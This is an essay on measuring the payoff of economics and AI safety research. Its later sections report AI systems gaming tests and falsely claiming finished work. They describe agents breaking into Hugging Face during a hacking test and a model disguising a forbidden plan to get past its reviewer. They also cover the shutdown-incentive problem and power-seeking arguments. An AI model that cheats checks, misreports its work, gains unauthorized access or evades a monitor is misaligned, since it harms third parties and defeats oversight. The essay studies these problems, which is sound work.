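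Most programmes allow only short cycles, usually of two or three pairs, because hospitals prefer to do all the operations in a cycle at about the same time, and three pairs already need six operations. Donors have the right to withdraw at any time. If the operations were spread out, Anna's husband might give his kidney to Ben, and then Carla's brother might back out, leaving Anna with no kidney and no donor to offer in exchange.

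The program also has to choose between overlapping cycles, because each donor can give only one kidney. Suppose there are four pairs in a row, and each can swap only with its neighbours. If a hospital arranges the first swap it notices, and that swap is between the two middle pairs, it helps two patients and leaves the end pairs unmatched. Matching the first pair with the second and the third with the fourth helps all four patients. With hundreds of pairs, nobody could reliably find the best combination by eye.

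Surgeons had thought of kidney exchanges, and carried out a few, before economists became involved. In the mid-2000s the economists Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver worked with surgeons in New England to set up an organised exchange that matched donors and patients systematically. Exchanges in the United States have since led to thousands of transplants. Economists can't take credit for all of these, since surgeons did the operations and would probably have organised something similar eventually.

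But very little of the benefit of kidney exchange is a transfer. If the donor would not otherwise have given, the exchange adds a kidney to the supply. This is true even when the patient would otherwise have received a kidney from someone who had died, because those kidneys are scarce and the one the patient no longer needs goes to somebody else on the waiting list. Kidney exchange is probably a better example than the auctions of how economics has visibly helped people, even though the sums of money are far smaller.

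### Putting a price on policy research

Most social scientists study policies and advise on them rather than running trials or designing markets, and officials may or may not listen. *What's Economics Worth?* (Pardey and Smith, 2004) collects attempts to value such work. According to the publisher's summary, economists had carefully measured the returns to science and technology but "paid little or no attention to valuing their own work".

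The agricultural economist Bruce Gardner's *Returns to policy-related social science research in agriculture* (1999) values policy research by the decisions it might improve, much as GiveWell values a proposed trial. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 70% chance that ending a trade restriction would gain the country $100 million and a 30% chance that it would lose $50 million. Without further research, she would end it, for an expected gain of $55 million. A perfectly reliable study would let her keep the restriction if ending it would cause a loss, which raises the expected gain to $70 million. The study is therefore worth the $15 million difference, much less than the $100 million the country might gain from ending the restriction.

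Economists usually work backwards from a reform that has already happened. Ryan (1999) did this for the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) in *Assessing the Impact of Rice Policy Changes in Viet Nam*. IFPRI's researchers had surveyed more than 3,000 farmers, traders and millers and built a model of the country's food markets. They advised the government that it could relax its restrictions on exporting rice and on moving it within the country without endangering food supplies. The government relaxed both between 1995 and 1997.

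Ryan did not credit IFPRI with the reforms themselves, since Vietnam was already opening its economy and lenders such as the World Bank were also involved. He asked officials and others how much sooner the changes had come because of the research. The few who gave a figure said anywhere from at least six months to more than two years. He took one year as a cautious estimate and two as an optimistic one. The project had cost less than $1 million. Reforming one year earlier was worth $45 million to Vietnam, or 56 times the cost, and reforming two years earlier was worth $91 million, or 114 times.

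These numbers are impressive, but there are reasons for caution. Ryan calculated the benefits with the same model that IFPRI had used for its advice, so if the model overestimated the effects of reform, his estimate of the research's value was also too high. He also counted benefits starting in 1996, though the project did not formally end until March 1997. Starting a year later reduces the estimates by around a fifth. Governments can also reverse reforms, and in 1998 Vietnam temporarily stopped further increases in rice exports.

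It is hard to judge how much of a reform to credit to research (attribution). IAASTD's *Agriculture at a Crossroads* (2009), an international assessment of agricultural research, notes that many estimates of returns leave out what other people contributed. A separate difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the research (the counterfactual), which is often the same reform a few years later. Interviews are usually the best evidence available for both estimates.

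Suppose a reform is worth $100 million a year, and research helps a country adopt it three years sooner. The three extra years are worth $300 million. If 20% of that is attributed to the research, its share is $60 million, or about $54 million after discounting at 5% a year. Crediting the research with $100 million a year forever would wrongly assume that the country would never have adopted the reform without it.

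If the government would have waited three more years without the research, whatever anyone else did, the research produced the full $300 million benefit, and there is no reason to credit it with only a fifth. The 20% share makes sense if the researchers, a lender and some determined officials brought the reform forward together, but even then it is only a convention. If a reform needed all five of its contributors, each can truthfully say that the whole $300 million depended on its work, and their claims add up to $1.5 billion.

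People also don't usually choose at random which research to evaluate. Ryan says that IFPRI, which commissioned his study, had apparently picked the Vietnamese project because it presumed the project had led to significant changes. If the project in the example cost $2 million, the $60 million looks like a return of 30 to one. But if the funder had paid for 20 such projects and the other 19 changed nothing, it spent $40 million to get $60 million, a return of 1.5 to one. Even so, on Ryan's cautious estimate, one success like Vietnam would cover its own cost and that of 55 equally expensive failures. Gardner called his own valuations "highly conjectural" but still thought that substantial net gains were likely.

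*Review of What's Economics Worth?* (2007) is less generous about why economists took up the question. It describes them as hoping for "a bit of useful self-promotion" and concludes that some of the critical questions are intractable.

### What "provable" means

People who call the benefits of social science provable may mean that researchers have measured a programme's effect. Researchers have done this for the Indian consulting and the Brazilian audits, although the consulting study covered only 17 firms and the audit study measured only the number of irregularities. These results are good evidence for a funder who wants to pay for more consulting or audits in similar places.

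They may instead mean that research deserves credit for a change in policy. The link is easy to trace for the spectrum auctions, because governments used rules that economists had written. For the Vietnamese reforms, it depends on what officials told an interviewer would have happened without the research. Ryan's estimate is reasonable, but no one could disprove a sceptic's claim that the research had saved only three months.

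Or they may mean that research of this kind pays off on average. Ryan cites a review of 294 studies of agricultural research, mostly biological and physical, in which the average rate of return was 58.6% but nearly all the estimates lay between 0.4% and 1,480%. The estimates also depend on method. When three economists changed their assumptions about how long research on American agriculture keeps having an effect, the estimated return fell from nearly 50% to less than 10%. Social science has no comparable body of estimates, and with results this varied, even a reliable average would be little help in predicting the return on the next project.

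The benefit of this research is easiest to prove where the least research remains to be done. A funder who wants a nearly certain gain for people alive now should therefore probably pay for something economists have already tested, such as audits. The benefit of a new study is uncertain, as it is in technical work on AI, though the funder can at least look at how similar studies turned out.

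## How reliable the findings are and how often they are used

Similar studies have often turned out worse than they first looked. Whoever funds a new study needs its result to be right and somebody to act on it. Researchers have measured how often each happens, and neither is close to certain.

### Running the studies again

The largest recent test of social-science findings comes from SCORE, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). As part of SCORE, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018 (*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). They counted a replication as successful if it found an effect in the same direction as the original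 and the effect was statistically significant, meaning too large to be easily explained by chance. By this standard, 49.3% of the papers replicated. For about 10% of the papers, the new evidence showed a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction.

Tyner and colleagues found that the effects also shrank. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.25 means that one thing accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, compared with only 1% for a correlation of 0.10. A policy that was worth its cost at the original effect size might not be worth it at the smaller one.

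These are the results for the four fields closest to research on governments and companies:

| Field | Papers tested | Share that held up | Median original effect | Median effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Economics had the lowest share of any field in the project, but that figure is based on only 24 papers, and chance could easily produce differences of this size between fields.

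Earlier projects had similar results, including two in which Colin Camerer and his co-authors repeated laboratory experiments in economics (2016) and social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Tyner and colleagues write that across hundreds of attempts in these and other projects, about half of the replications with adequate samples found a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects were on average about half as large as the originals. The lowest well-known figure is for psychology, where researchers repeated 100 papers in the early 2010s and matched the original results 39% of the time (The New York Times, 2026).

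The "about half" figure depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues used 13 measures, and the share of papers that passed ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest figure comes from pooling the old and new data, so the original result is counted as evidence for itself. They also tried to replicate only positive results, some of which were bound to be due to chance, so somewhat smaller effects were to be expected.

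The figure doesn't apply directly to large field trials such as the one in the Indian weaving firms, because teams chose studies they had the time and money to repeat. Tyner and colleagues say expensive studies could plausibly be either more or less reliable. A funder could reasonably start from even odds for an unfamiliar positive finding, then adjust for the study's size and design.

### What a failed replication proves

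A single failed replication doesn't show that the original claim was false, because a replication can miss a real effect by chance. Tyner and colleagues' typical replication was almost certain to detect an effect as large as the original one, but the true effect may be smaller. Their median sample was 545, and a replication of that size would miss a true correlation of 0.10 about 35% of the time.

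Suppose someone is 70% sure there is an effect of this smaller size and otherwise expects none. After one failed replication of that size, she should be about 46% sure, which leaves the question fairly open. After a second, she should be about 23% sure.

The researchers who ran the replication may also have tested a slightly different question. Tyner and colleagues imagine a team repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as an example. The team could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original study. The team might also make a mistake in carrying out the new study.

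A difference in setting does little to reassure a funder, because a Peruvian minister who copied a reform from Punjab would still have wasted her money if it failed in Peru.

A finding can also replicate when the researchers have misunderstood its cause. If rich countries have better ministries and also employ more graduates in them, researchers who attribute the better ministries to the graduates will get the same result each time they repeat the study, even if the graduates make no difference.

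### Why published effects are too large

Even when an effect is real, the published estimate may be several times too high. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) were able to check this for nudges because two American "nudge units" gave them the results of every trial they had run, including the disappointing ones. Nudges change how an organisation presents a choice without removing any option or significantly changing what it costs, and nudge units design and test them for government bodies. One trial tested a letter encouraging members of the armed forces to re-enrol in a savings plan.

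DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these trials, which covered 23 million people, with trials published in academic journals. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

Much of this gap comes from publication bias, in which striking results are published more often than dull ones. The bias does the most damage when trials are small. In a 2020 version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos reported that the median academic nudge reached 484 people, while the median nudge-unit nudge reached 10,006. An academic trial of median size could reliably detect only effects of about 6.3 points or more, compared with 0.8 for the nudge units.

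To see how this inflates the average, suppose that every nudge really raises take-up by 1.4 points and that journals publish only significant improvements. In a small academic trial, the estimate would usually fall by chance between about −3 and +6 points, and it would have to reach roughly 4.4 to be significant. About one trial in eleven would reach that threshold, and those trials would show an average effect of about 5.5 points. The published average would be almost four times too high, even though each paper reported its results honestly. With 10,000 people in each group, nearly every trial would give a significant result, and the published average would be about right.

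This selection can happen even if journals reject nothing, because researchers may not write up a trial that found nothing. In the academic sample, papers whose best result just passed the usual threshold for significance outnumbered those that just missed it by more than four to one, which is a clear sign of selection. The nudge units' trials showed no such imbalance.

In the published version, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Their estimate implies that academic nudges would have averaged around 3.6 points without selective publication. Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

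Selection may also have done some good, since the published nudges probably include some unusually good ideas. DellaVigna and Linos can't say how many, because the nudge units didn't repeat the academic trials exactly. A gain of 1.4 points can still be worthwhile, because a city that rewords a letter it already sends to a million people gets another 14,000 of them to do what it asks, at almost no extra cost. But people expect more. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to guess the nudge units' average, the median guess was 4 points. People who worked on nudges for a living guessed 1.95.

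### Telling mayors what works

Correct research can also go unused because the people in charge have never heard of it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested this in Brazil. In one experiment, 764 local officials, most of them mayors, received lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to learn the findings of a study of early-childhood programmes. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Most changed their beliefs after seeing the result, but about a quarter didn't.

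The other experiment measured what mayors did. At a convention for newly elected mayors, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, though some never received the invitation because their contact details were out of date.

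Researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from a base of about 32%. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the estimate just misses the conventional threshold for significance. Many other published effects have turned out to be smaller than first reported, so a cautious reader might expect the same here. Fewer than four in ten invited mayors came, so inviting 100 mayors led to only about four more municipalities using reminder letters.

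Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation with no research behind it would have worked just as well. They chose reminder letters partly because these are cheap, easy to send and not obviously controversial, so persuading a mayor to build nurseries would presumably be harder.

### When the city ran the trial itself

Ignorance does not seem to be the main obstacle. If it were, cities would adopt any measure that worked when they tested it on their own residents. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with one of the nudge units. City staff had helped to design the nudges, which were cheap and had already cleared any political objections. Two to six years later, the cities were using the nudge in 27% of cases.

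The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 30% of the nudges with a significant benefit and 25% of those that apparently did nothing or made things worse. They adopted nudges with large effects more often, but with so few trials this could be chance.

Whether the city kept the new version depended most on whether it had already been sending the letter or email before the trial. The city kept it in 14 of the 21 cases where the trial only changed the wording of an existing letter or email, but in only 6 of the 52 cases where the trial introduced a new letter. That is a difference of 55 percentage points, while academics and nudge-unit staff had expected 11.

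DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason for this gap is organisational inertia. Someone at the city already has the job of sending an existing letter, and changing the text takes an afternoon, but a new letter needs somebody to take it on every year, and after the trial nobody did. The cities that dropped a new letter generally sent nothing in its place. The cost of postage doesn't explain the gap, because it was just as wide for emails and other online messages.

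### Ignorance, unwillingness and routine

Governments can fail to use good research for different reasons, and a remedy for one may be useless for another. Some of the Brazilian mayors apparently lacked information, and a short talk changed what they did. The American cities had produced the information themselves but lacked a routine for acting on it. When DellaVigna and colleagues asked city employees what would most help them adopt successful nudges, a key answer was for senior decision-makers to make it a priority. Stronger evidence and simple reminders ranked last.

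Neither study is much help in understanding governments that are unwilling to act, because both tested measures that hardly anyone would oppose. The audits in Brazil are more informative. A mayor who steals from the school-lunch budget already knows that it harms children, so more research on the harm would probably have achieved nothing. The audits reduced corruption mainly by making mayors afraid of prosecution.

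Information can also have more effect where a related routine already exists. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session had more influence in municipalities that already sent messages to taxpayers, though they acknowledge another possible explanation.

DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that if the cities had adopted every effective nudge, the outcomes they cared about would have improved by 2.70 percentage points on average. The actual improvement was 0.89, so two thirds of the possible gain from finished research was lost. This is another reason for a funder to pay for measures economists have already tested, for instance by funding a city employee to keep them going, before paying for a new trial. Any new trial should test a change to something the office already does, unless somebody has agreed beforehand to carry on with the new task.

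### What economists get rewarded for

A funder who wants new research also has to find economists willing to work on the right questions. Noy and Noy (2022), in *The Short-Termism of 'Hard' Economics*, argue that the profession's norms steer economists away from questions about large, rare and distant events. Following the economist George Akerlof, they blame an excessive preference for "hardness", which means favouring mathematics over verbal argument, numbers over interviews, and proof of cause over description.

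To show clearly that one thing causes another, economists need a natural experiment like Brazil's audit lottery, and usually a great deal of data. Most large datasets go back only to the 1980s or 1990s and cover mainly rich countries. It is easier to isolate the effect of a small policy change than of a regime change, and there is no data on catastrophes that have never happened. Noy and Noy say that economists therefore write hundreds of papers on whether a particular factor affects an outcome, and very few on which factors matter most.

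When economists do take on a large danger, they may simplify it too much. William Nordhaus's pioneering model of climate change calculates the damage from warming like this:

*D = 0.00236 × T²*

Here *T* is the number of degrees the world has warmed since preindustrial times, and *D* is the damage as a share of world output. At six degrees of warming, *D* is about 8.5%. The equation leaves out tipping points and the chance that the damage turns out far worse. Noy and Noy think economists accepted it because it is simple to work with and they were reluctant to use softer evidence, such as experts' estimates of extreme risks.

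Noy and Noy find the same pattern in work on AI. By 2022 economists had written many papers about automation, unemployment and inequality, for which they had past data. A few prominent economists had also considered much more drastic changes, but only in working papers or book chapters. Noy and Noy were writing in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, and the leading journals may have become more open to the subject since.

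Money may not be enough to change this. Promotion in economics depends heavily on publishing in five journals, and Noy and Noy believe that most economists would easily choose a paper in one of them over a large research grant. A foundation that only gives economists more money should therefore expect more studies like their current ones, and few on how AI companies behave in a race or how a dictatorship might become permanent.

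One could reply that these norms are the reason to trust economists at all. Noy and Noy accept much of this. They say economists are much less likely than other social scientists to mistake a correlation for a cause, and they want to relax the norms only at the margin. One could also argue that if fewer than half of the tested papers held up in a field with such strict standards, a field that relied on interviews and expert guesses might do worse, and nobody would find out in time on questions about the distant future.

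However, a hard method doesn't guarantee a reliable result. Both the academic nudge trials and the nudge units assigned people at random, but the academic trials' published average was still far too high. The nudge units were more reliable because they used large samples and kept a record of every result. Economists could adopt some of the same safeguards for softer research, such as publishing their plans in advance and reporting even dull results. Journals that reward clean and striking results may even make selective publication worse.

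Noy and Noy also object that economists treat evidence as either good enough or worthless. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that inspectors will go easy on AI companies that pay their wages. Interviews with inspectors in other industries can't isolate a cause, but if the complaints in them would be twice as likely if such pay makes inspectors lenient than if it doesn't, she should raise her estimate to about 46%. If she dismissed the interviews as worthless, she would stay at 30%, and the difference might change her decision.

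It is reasonable to demand hard evidence where it can be obtained, but a mistake to neglect a question just because it can't be answered that way. Noy and Noy warn, however, that working on such questions is currently a bad career move for doctoral students who want an academic job. They suggest starting with the senior economists who edit the journals and influence hiring, because their jobs are safe.

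## What early technical work on AI has produced

Technical AI researchers should be held to the same standards as economists. Some of their early work is now more than ten years old, so we can ask what they predicted, what they built, who used it, and whether somebody else would have done it anyway. Their record is poor on the theory of ideal agents, better on predicting faults, and best on training methods, though the most successful of these methods may also have sped up AI development.

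### A theory of agents nobody had built

The theory came mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its plans in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They accepted that smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away, and chose problems that researchers could start on at once, that few others were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, on subjects such as decision theory and how an AI could learn people's values.

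Soares and Fallenstein wanted a description of intelligent behaviour in general, so that developers would have a better reason to trust a system than its good behaviour in tests. They compared this to describing ideal play in chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that considers every move, every reply, and so on to the end of the game. No computer can do all of that, but programmers can judge their shortcuts by how well they approximate the ideal player.

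One early problem was how to design a system that accepts shutdown. Suppose an AI gets 10 points for finishing its task and none if somebody presses its off button. It has a reason to stop people from pressing the button. If its designers offer 20 points for shutting down, it has a reason to press the button itself. Offering 10 points either way removes both reasons, but also leaves the AI with no reason to keep the button working. Soares and Fallenstein considered a method of this sort only a partial solution.

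MIRI made some progress. Its *New paper* (2016) claims a "major breakthrough in logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. For example, someone who hasn't worked out the millionth digit of pi should think there is a one in ten chance that it is 7, even though the answer is fixed. In the same announcement, MIRI said it would spend about half its time on a new machine learning agenda.

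In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed five of what MIRI considered its best recent results, with help from technical advisers and eight academics. It found "relatively limited progress". According to a summary of Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), the reviewers agreed that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Companies build today's most capable AI systems with deep learning, which means training large networks on examples. The foundation still gave MIRI $500,000, partly because MIRI had described the alignment problem early. It later recommended another $3.75 million over three years.

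Soares and Fallenstein were better at predicting problems than at solving them. They warned that people might build very capable systems using methods they poorly understood, before anyone had a theory of those systems, which is roughly what happened. They also expected that nobody could fully specify people's intentions, so systems would have to learn them. In a LessWrong discussion, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a reader doubted that a useful safety theory could come before the capabilities it was about, and thought that having even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable. Most of the useful work since then has been on real models, as this reader expected.

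Later researchers used the problems defined in this early work more than its solutions. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training AI systems on human judgements, cites Soares and Fallenstein among those whose problem definitions it builds on. The early work probably would not have happened without MIRI, because hardly anyone else was doing it, but it is hard to point to a system it made safer.

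### From research to raising an alarm

In 2017 MIRI began a second research push with more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, co-author of the 2014 agenda, wrote that the push had "largely failed" (quoted in Bourgon, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*). MIRI had changed course before. Its founders set it up in 2000 to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky, one of the founders, decided that this was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003.

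By 2023 MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Meanwhile, the release of ChatGPT had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss the danger. Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) lists "broad public communication and policy change" as the organization's new top priority. MIRI (2025) says it has "pivoted to raising an alarm". For 2026 it expected to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, much of it about governance. It still funds a small amount of technical alignment research. Bourgon's update includes a dissenting note from someone at MIRI who thought the organization was best at research and wanted more technical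 work that regulators could use, such as work on safety standards.

A sceptic could say that MIRI started early, kept going for about twenty years, and still gave up before the danger arrived. MIRI could answer that it gave up because time was short, which is a reason to have started earlier or with more people. MIRI's failure is only weak evidence about methods it never worked on, though MIRI is pessimistic about most of those too.

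The change also brought MIRI closer to research on governments and corporations. Its governance team studies questions such as whether governments could monitor the computing power that companies use to train AI. This research is aimed at stopping one technology, and would do little to improve, for example, a ministry's purchasing.

### Faults that researchers named in advance

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes several kinds of accident that could happen with ordinary machine learning, including harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. In one hypothetical example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess learns to disable its vision.

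Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, mentions a 2017 example in which researchers gave a simulated system the task of minimising the number of tomatoes it could see that needed water. The system learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none.

Much more capable systems now do this too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, quotes developers' reported results on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because no honest method could have succeeded on these tasks. But the paper says that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder.

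In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, some of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that agents meant to work in isolation had cooperated on the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Reward hacking and harmful side effects both describe this incident well, since the test harmed a real company that had no part in it. The 2016 problems mostly concern a single system, however, and in this incident many systems cooperated. A study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. If this is common, people who study organisations may have more to offer than they did when the typical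 worry was a single robot.

Amodei and colleagues deserve only some of the credit for foreseeing reward hacking. By 1991, economists had described employees who neglect whatever nobody measures. Soares and Fallenstein also mention a 2002 experiment in which a program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned part of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Anyone training AI systems would have run into the problem before long, and developers still haven't solved it ten years after Amodei and colleagues named it. Their paper's main benefit was probably that researchers started building tests for such faults sooner.

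### Training from human preferences

Technical researchers have the strongest claim to have built something useful in the case of training from human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a way to train a system when nobody can write down a good reward:

1. The system tries different behaviours.
2. A person watches two short clips of them and picks the better one.
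3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The system trains to earn high scores from the reward model, and the process repeats.

The reward model treats each choice as partly random. If it gives clip A a score of *a* and clip B a score of *b*, the chance that a person prefers A is:

*P(A preferred) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)*

Two behaviours with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the one a person prefers, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring behaviour's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

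Companies later used the same idea to turn language models into assistants, including ChatGPT. Meta's Llama 2-Chat used more than 1.4 million human comparisons (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The method has a clear near-term benefit, since people get more helpful answers and fewer harmful ones. A known weakness is that a model trained for people's approval can learn to flatter them or hide its mistakes.

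Critics argue that the method also sped up AI development. Critch worries that companies can sell an AI system sooner once it does what customers want, and this seems to have happened with ChatGPT, whose success brought money and competitors into the field. But a company that wanted a useful chatbot had strong reasons to develop a similar method, and could have made some of the same progress by training on written examples of good answers. If safety researchers produced the method two years earlier than companies would have, they are responsible for two years of its benefits and at most two years of acceleration.

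Two years could still matter a lot if other safety work needed that time. But Bourgon's account suggests that the release of ChatGPT also made governments take the danger more seriously. Nobody knows which effect was larger, so it would be wrong to count the method as a pure gain for safety or as proof that alignment research backfires.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can now do some of this work. Chen and colleagues, two of whom have ties to Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

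For each fault, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the smaller model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The copies shared their results on a forum. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed:

*Gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)*

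A model that improves from 60% to 90% has closed three quarters of the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results using a geometric mean. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is about 43%. A method that made no improvement on one test would score zero. This makes it hard to score well while neglecting part of the job, as the agent did in the two-task example.

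Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, and kept one test for each fault hidden. The leading method improved the model's score on the hidden test for all ten faults. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always appeared in a separate automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

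Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the automated researchers with 28 human researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to propose a method. The humans covered seven of the faults, and the best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, the paper reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

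Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison wasn't equal. The human researchers had one attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score. Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it, much as selective publication inflated the effects of nudges reported in academic studies. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field.

In an early trial on a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its score on the automated audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve the model's results on that same audit, so the 65% score may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere.

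Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most cases involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in others Claude tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the program that reviewed it. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because a case counted only if another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it.

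### What is left for people to do

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the human ideas made no difference. They put the cost of an automated researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 they paid people. These results give funders a reason to hesitate before paying people to think of more fixes for faults that already have good tests.

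However, the automated researchers relied heavily on what people had already published. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on a technique from a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model on preferences, an approach that goes back to Christiano and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues removed the initial literature review, the share of the gap closed for sycophancy fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. People had also identified the faults and built most of the tests. Automation therefore makes it more valuable to discover a new fault and work out how to measure it, because the automated search for a fix can't begin until someone has done both.

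It is much less clear that AI systems can do the rest of alignment research. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 that nobody could safely delegate a problem to a highly intelligent agent with reasons to deceive its programmers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that delegation could go badly wrong even without deliberate deception. They worry about tasks that have no clear measure of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what good results on honesty tests imply about a more capable model. Training rewards work that looks right to human reviewers, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones the reviewers miss.

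Correct findings can together lead to a false conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer runs five safety tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all five miss it is about one in 3,000 if the tests fail independently, but could be as high as one in five if they share a blind spot. Copies of the same AI system are especially likely to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, but Chen and colleagues accept that their own results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

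### From cheating to seeking power

Cheating on a test is far less extreme than taking over the world. Many arguments for catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would find power useful and therefore seek it. Thorstad thinks this combines claims of very different strength. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that agents would pursue it, still less that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

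He also criticises attempts to prove the point mathematically. In a simple example, an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three possible outcomes, and it ranks all four outcomes from best to worst. Shutting down comes first in only a quarter of the possible rankings. In 2021 Alexander Turner and his co-authors proved a far more general result, that an agent does better by keeping its options open under most ways of shuffling its values.

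Thorstad replies that nobody creates an agent by shuffling values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reverse values are just as easy to write down, but it isn't mere luck that he doesn't hold them. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By Turner's reasoning, most agents would then choose Dreamland, so the danger would be easy to fix. If a clever agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, then counting states is little help in predicting whether it would avoid shutdown.

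These are good objections to the proofs, but Thorstad's evidence about real systems is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but not that it would act on it. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar distinction in 2014, pointing out that people know what sex evolved for and use contraceptives anyway. When Claude disguised a forbidden plan in Chen and colleagues' study, its written reasoning showed that it knew the reviewer would object.

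The Hugging Face incident also goes beyond the examples Thorstad discusses. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's systems to learn about a test, which is closer to robbing the bank than to wanting money. This is evidence that capable systems will sometimes gain unauthorized access when it serves a narrow goal, but not that they want control over humanity, so Thorstad's objection to that last step still stands.

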